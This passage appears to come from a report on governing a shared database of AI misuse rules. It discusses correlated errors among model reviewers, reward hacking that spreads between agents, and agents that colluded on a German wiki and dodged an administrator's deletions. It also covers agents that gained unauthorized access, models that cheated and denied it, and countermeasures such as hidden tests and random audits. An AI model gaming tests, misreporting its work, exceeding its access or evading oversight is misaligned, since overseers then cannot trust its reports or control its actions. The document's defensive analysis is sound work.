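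This 60% can't simply replace the 0.6 in the formula. If reviewers vote yes or no on a rule, any two who are both wrong must have given the same answer, so their agreement is uninformative. The relevant measure is how often reviewers are wrong about the same rules.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the count above 2.6. People also share errors, but less. The corresponding figures for human annotators on this and two similar tasks were between 4.0 and 5.8.

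The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. An operator who deployed a rule without human review because nine different models approved it would therefore take a larger risk than the unanimous vote suggests.

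Models also shared errors in the more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

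Better models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

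Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An agent could submit correct code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by making its code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

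Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This is a serious problem for reputation scores, because the model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases. An agent that earned an almost clean record working alone could become almost certain to cheat after reading one entry. A hundred copies with equally clean records could all start cheating together, so a database would not spread its risk by relying on them.

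The "accepted" label had a strong effect. When a note in the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the label as permission, and that the teammate's code also gives them a method that works.

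Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. In one experiment with a single unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after a second warning.

To see how far cheating could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on the next problem. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When new agents took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Starting a new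 conversation for each rule may therefore be a simple precaution.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the company behind a model isn't a reliable guide to its behavior, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The rates could also be quite different for misuse-detection rules, because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

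A rule database could easily create the same situation. If it accepts any rule that blocks a known set of test prompts, an agent could submit a rule that recognizes those prompts and little else, and other agents could copy the approach once the database lists the rule as accepted. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Even describing how acceptance works may encourage cheating. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated before seeing anyone else do it. The operator has good reasons to publish its criteria, including antitrust law, but it can still keep the test prompts secret.

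### Agents that helped one another in secret

Agents in Vaid's experiments could see each other's work because the experiment required it, but agents elsewhere have created their own shared record. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They had to look up answers on the web under time pressure. They were supposed to read the internet but not write to it, but they found a way to post on a little-used German wiki, where they asked for answers and pooled results. When an administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

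The researchers behind the site could read the posts but not the agents' private reasoning, so they can only guess at the motives. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also communicated with one another before their July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The collusion.wiki researchers think that was a different group of agents.

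Operators usually look for collusion by searching for accounts that vote alike. But copies of one model may vote alike without communicating, because they make the same mistakes. Whether or not they colluded, such accounts should together count for little more than one vote. The cause does matter for penalties, though, because it would be unfair to expel honest owners for choosing the same model.

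### Making an owner answer for each agent

One remedy is to require every agent to name a person or company responsible for it. All of an owner's agents would share one score and one vote, so registering more copies would bring no extra influence, and the owner would have a reason to supervise them. The operator would have to verify the owners' identities, because open registries of AI agents, like those in the Anduin section, can contain huge numbers of Sybils.

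Registration doesn't cover accounts that an agent opens on its own. AISI would have been a reputable owner, but the fake accounts in its test would not have appeared under its name. An owner could also deny responsibility for such accounts, and the operator might be unable to link them to the owner.

An owner's score may also become outdated when the owner changes models. In the AISI scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1, despite the similar names. Owners could be required to report each change, and the operator could then review every rule from the new model by hand until it has its own record. This would delay useful rules whenever a company upgraded, which might be every few months.

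### Counting votes by model family

Owners who use the same model still share its errors, so the operator could also allow only one vote per model family. If fifty companies use Claude to review rules, their approvals would count as one vote. This would prevent the worst overcounting, but it wouldn't make the remaining votes independent. Kohli's nine models came from seven families, and seven votes with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to only about two independent votes.

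Family names also don't reveal every similarity between models. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by only about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on the other. A Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An agent's owner can also misreport which model it uses.

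It would be better to measure the correlations directly. The operator could give all reviewers a few hundred rules of known quality and record which ones each reviewer gets wrong. The correlations between pairs in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Two models with a correlation of 0.16 count as 1.7 independent reviewers, which is not much less than the whole panel of nine counts as. These figures depend on the task, so the operator would have to measure them on misuse rules and repeat the test when the models change. Human reviewers would add some independence, but only if they don't consult the same models.

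### Credentials for people, and lists of trusted newcomers

Personhood credentials are meant to prove that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who that person is. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one credential. The person can use it to open an account on each website, and the websites can't link those accounts.

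This would stop one agent from posing as a thousand people, unless it got a thousand credentials. But a credential holder can let an agent run the account or rent the account to somebody else. If a database accepts five issuers, one person might also get five accounts. The privacy that makes credentials attractive also prevents the operator from seeing whether a hundred voters work for the same company. And an agent that does useful work can take part only through a person's account, which may hide that it is an agent.

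Open-source projects have tried a less formal approach. In early 2026 the developer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people whom a trusted member has vouched for. Members can also denounce someone, and projects can use one another's lists. This makes it harder to flood a project with code written by agents, and contributors don't have to show a passport.

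A vouching list would not have kept out Jia Tan, whose work was good enough that Collin granted far more access than a vouch would. Sharing lists makes such a mistake more damaging, since one wrong vouch can give someone access to many projects at once. Limiting how many newcomers each member can vouch for, an idea from the trust-flow methods, could reduce the damage but would also keep some honest newcomers waiting. People could also use denunciations to bad-mouth honest contributors, and someone with no contacts may struggle to get a first vouch, even with a serious jailbreak to report.

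### What agents can check better than people

Banning agents would slow down a rule database, because much of the work is repetitive and people are slow at it. One 0DIN entry mentioned earlier lists 18 affected models. Testing that jailbreak 50 times on each model with each of the five standard test requests means producing and grading 4,500 responses. At a minute each, this would take a person 75 hours. Agents could do it in parallel in an afternoon and repeat it whenever a developer updates a model. They could also help a small company sort through the hits when it tests a rule on 300,000 prompts.

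Anthropic has used its own model for checking on a much larger scale. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automated first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person would need about 77 working years to read those at one a minute. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. But an earlier search by agents had missed some relevant transcripts, and a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share their blind spots.

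Agents are most useful where others can check their results without trusting them. For example, anyone with access to the model can rerun a jailbreak that an agent has reproduced. Having an ordinary program record the model's responses is safer than accepting an agent's summary. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an earlier AISI test cheated on security tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

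The operator's staff could rerun a random sample of each agent's results. If an agent has invented 5% of 1,000 results, rerunning 60 of them has about a 96% chance of exposing at least one. If it has invented only 1%, the chance falls to 46%, and the staff would need to rerun about 260 to raise it to 95%. They should choose the sample after the agent has submitted its work, so that it can't do the checked cases honestly and invent the rest.
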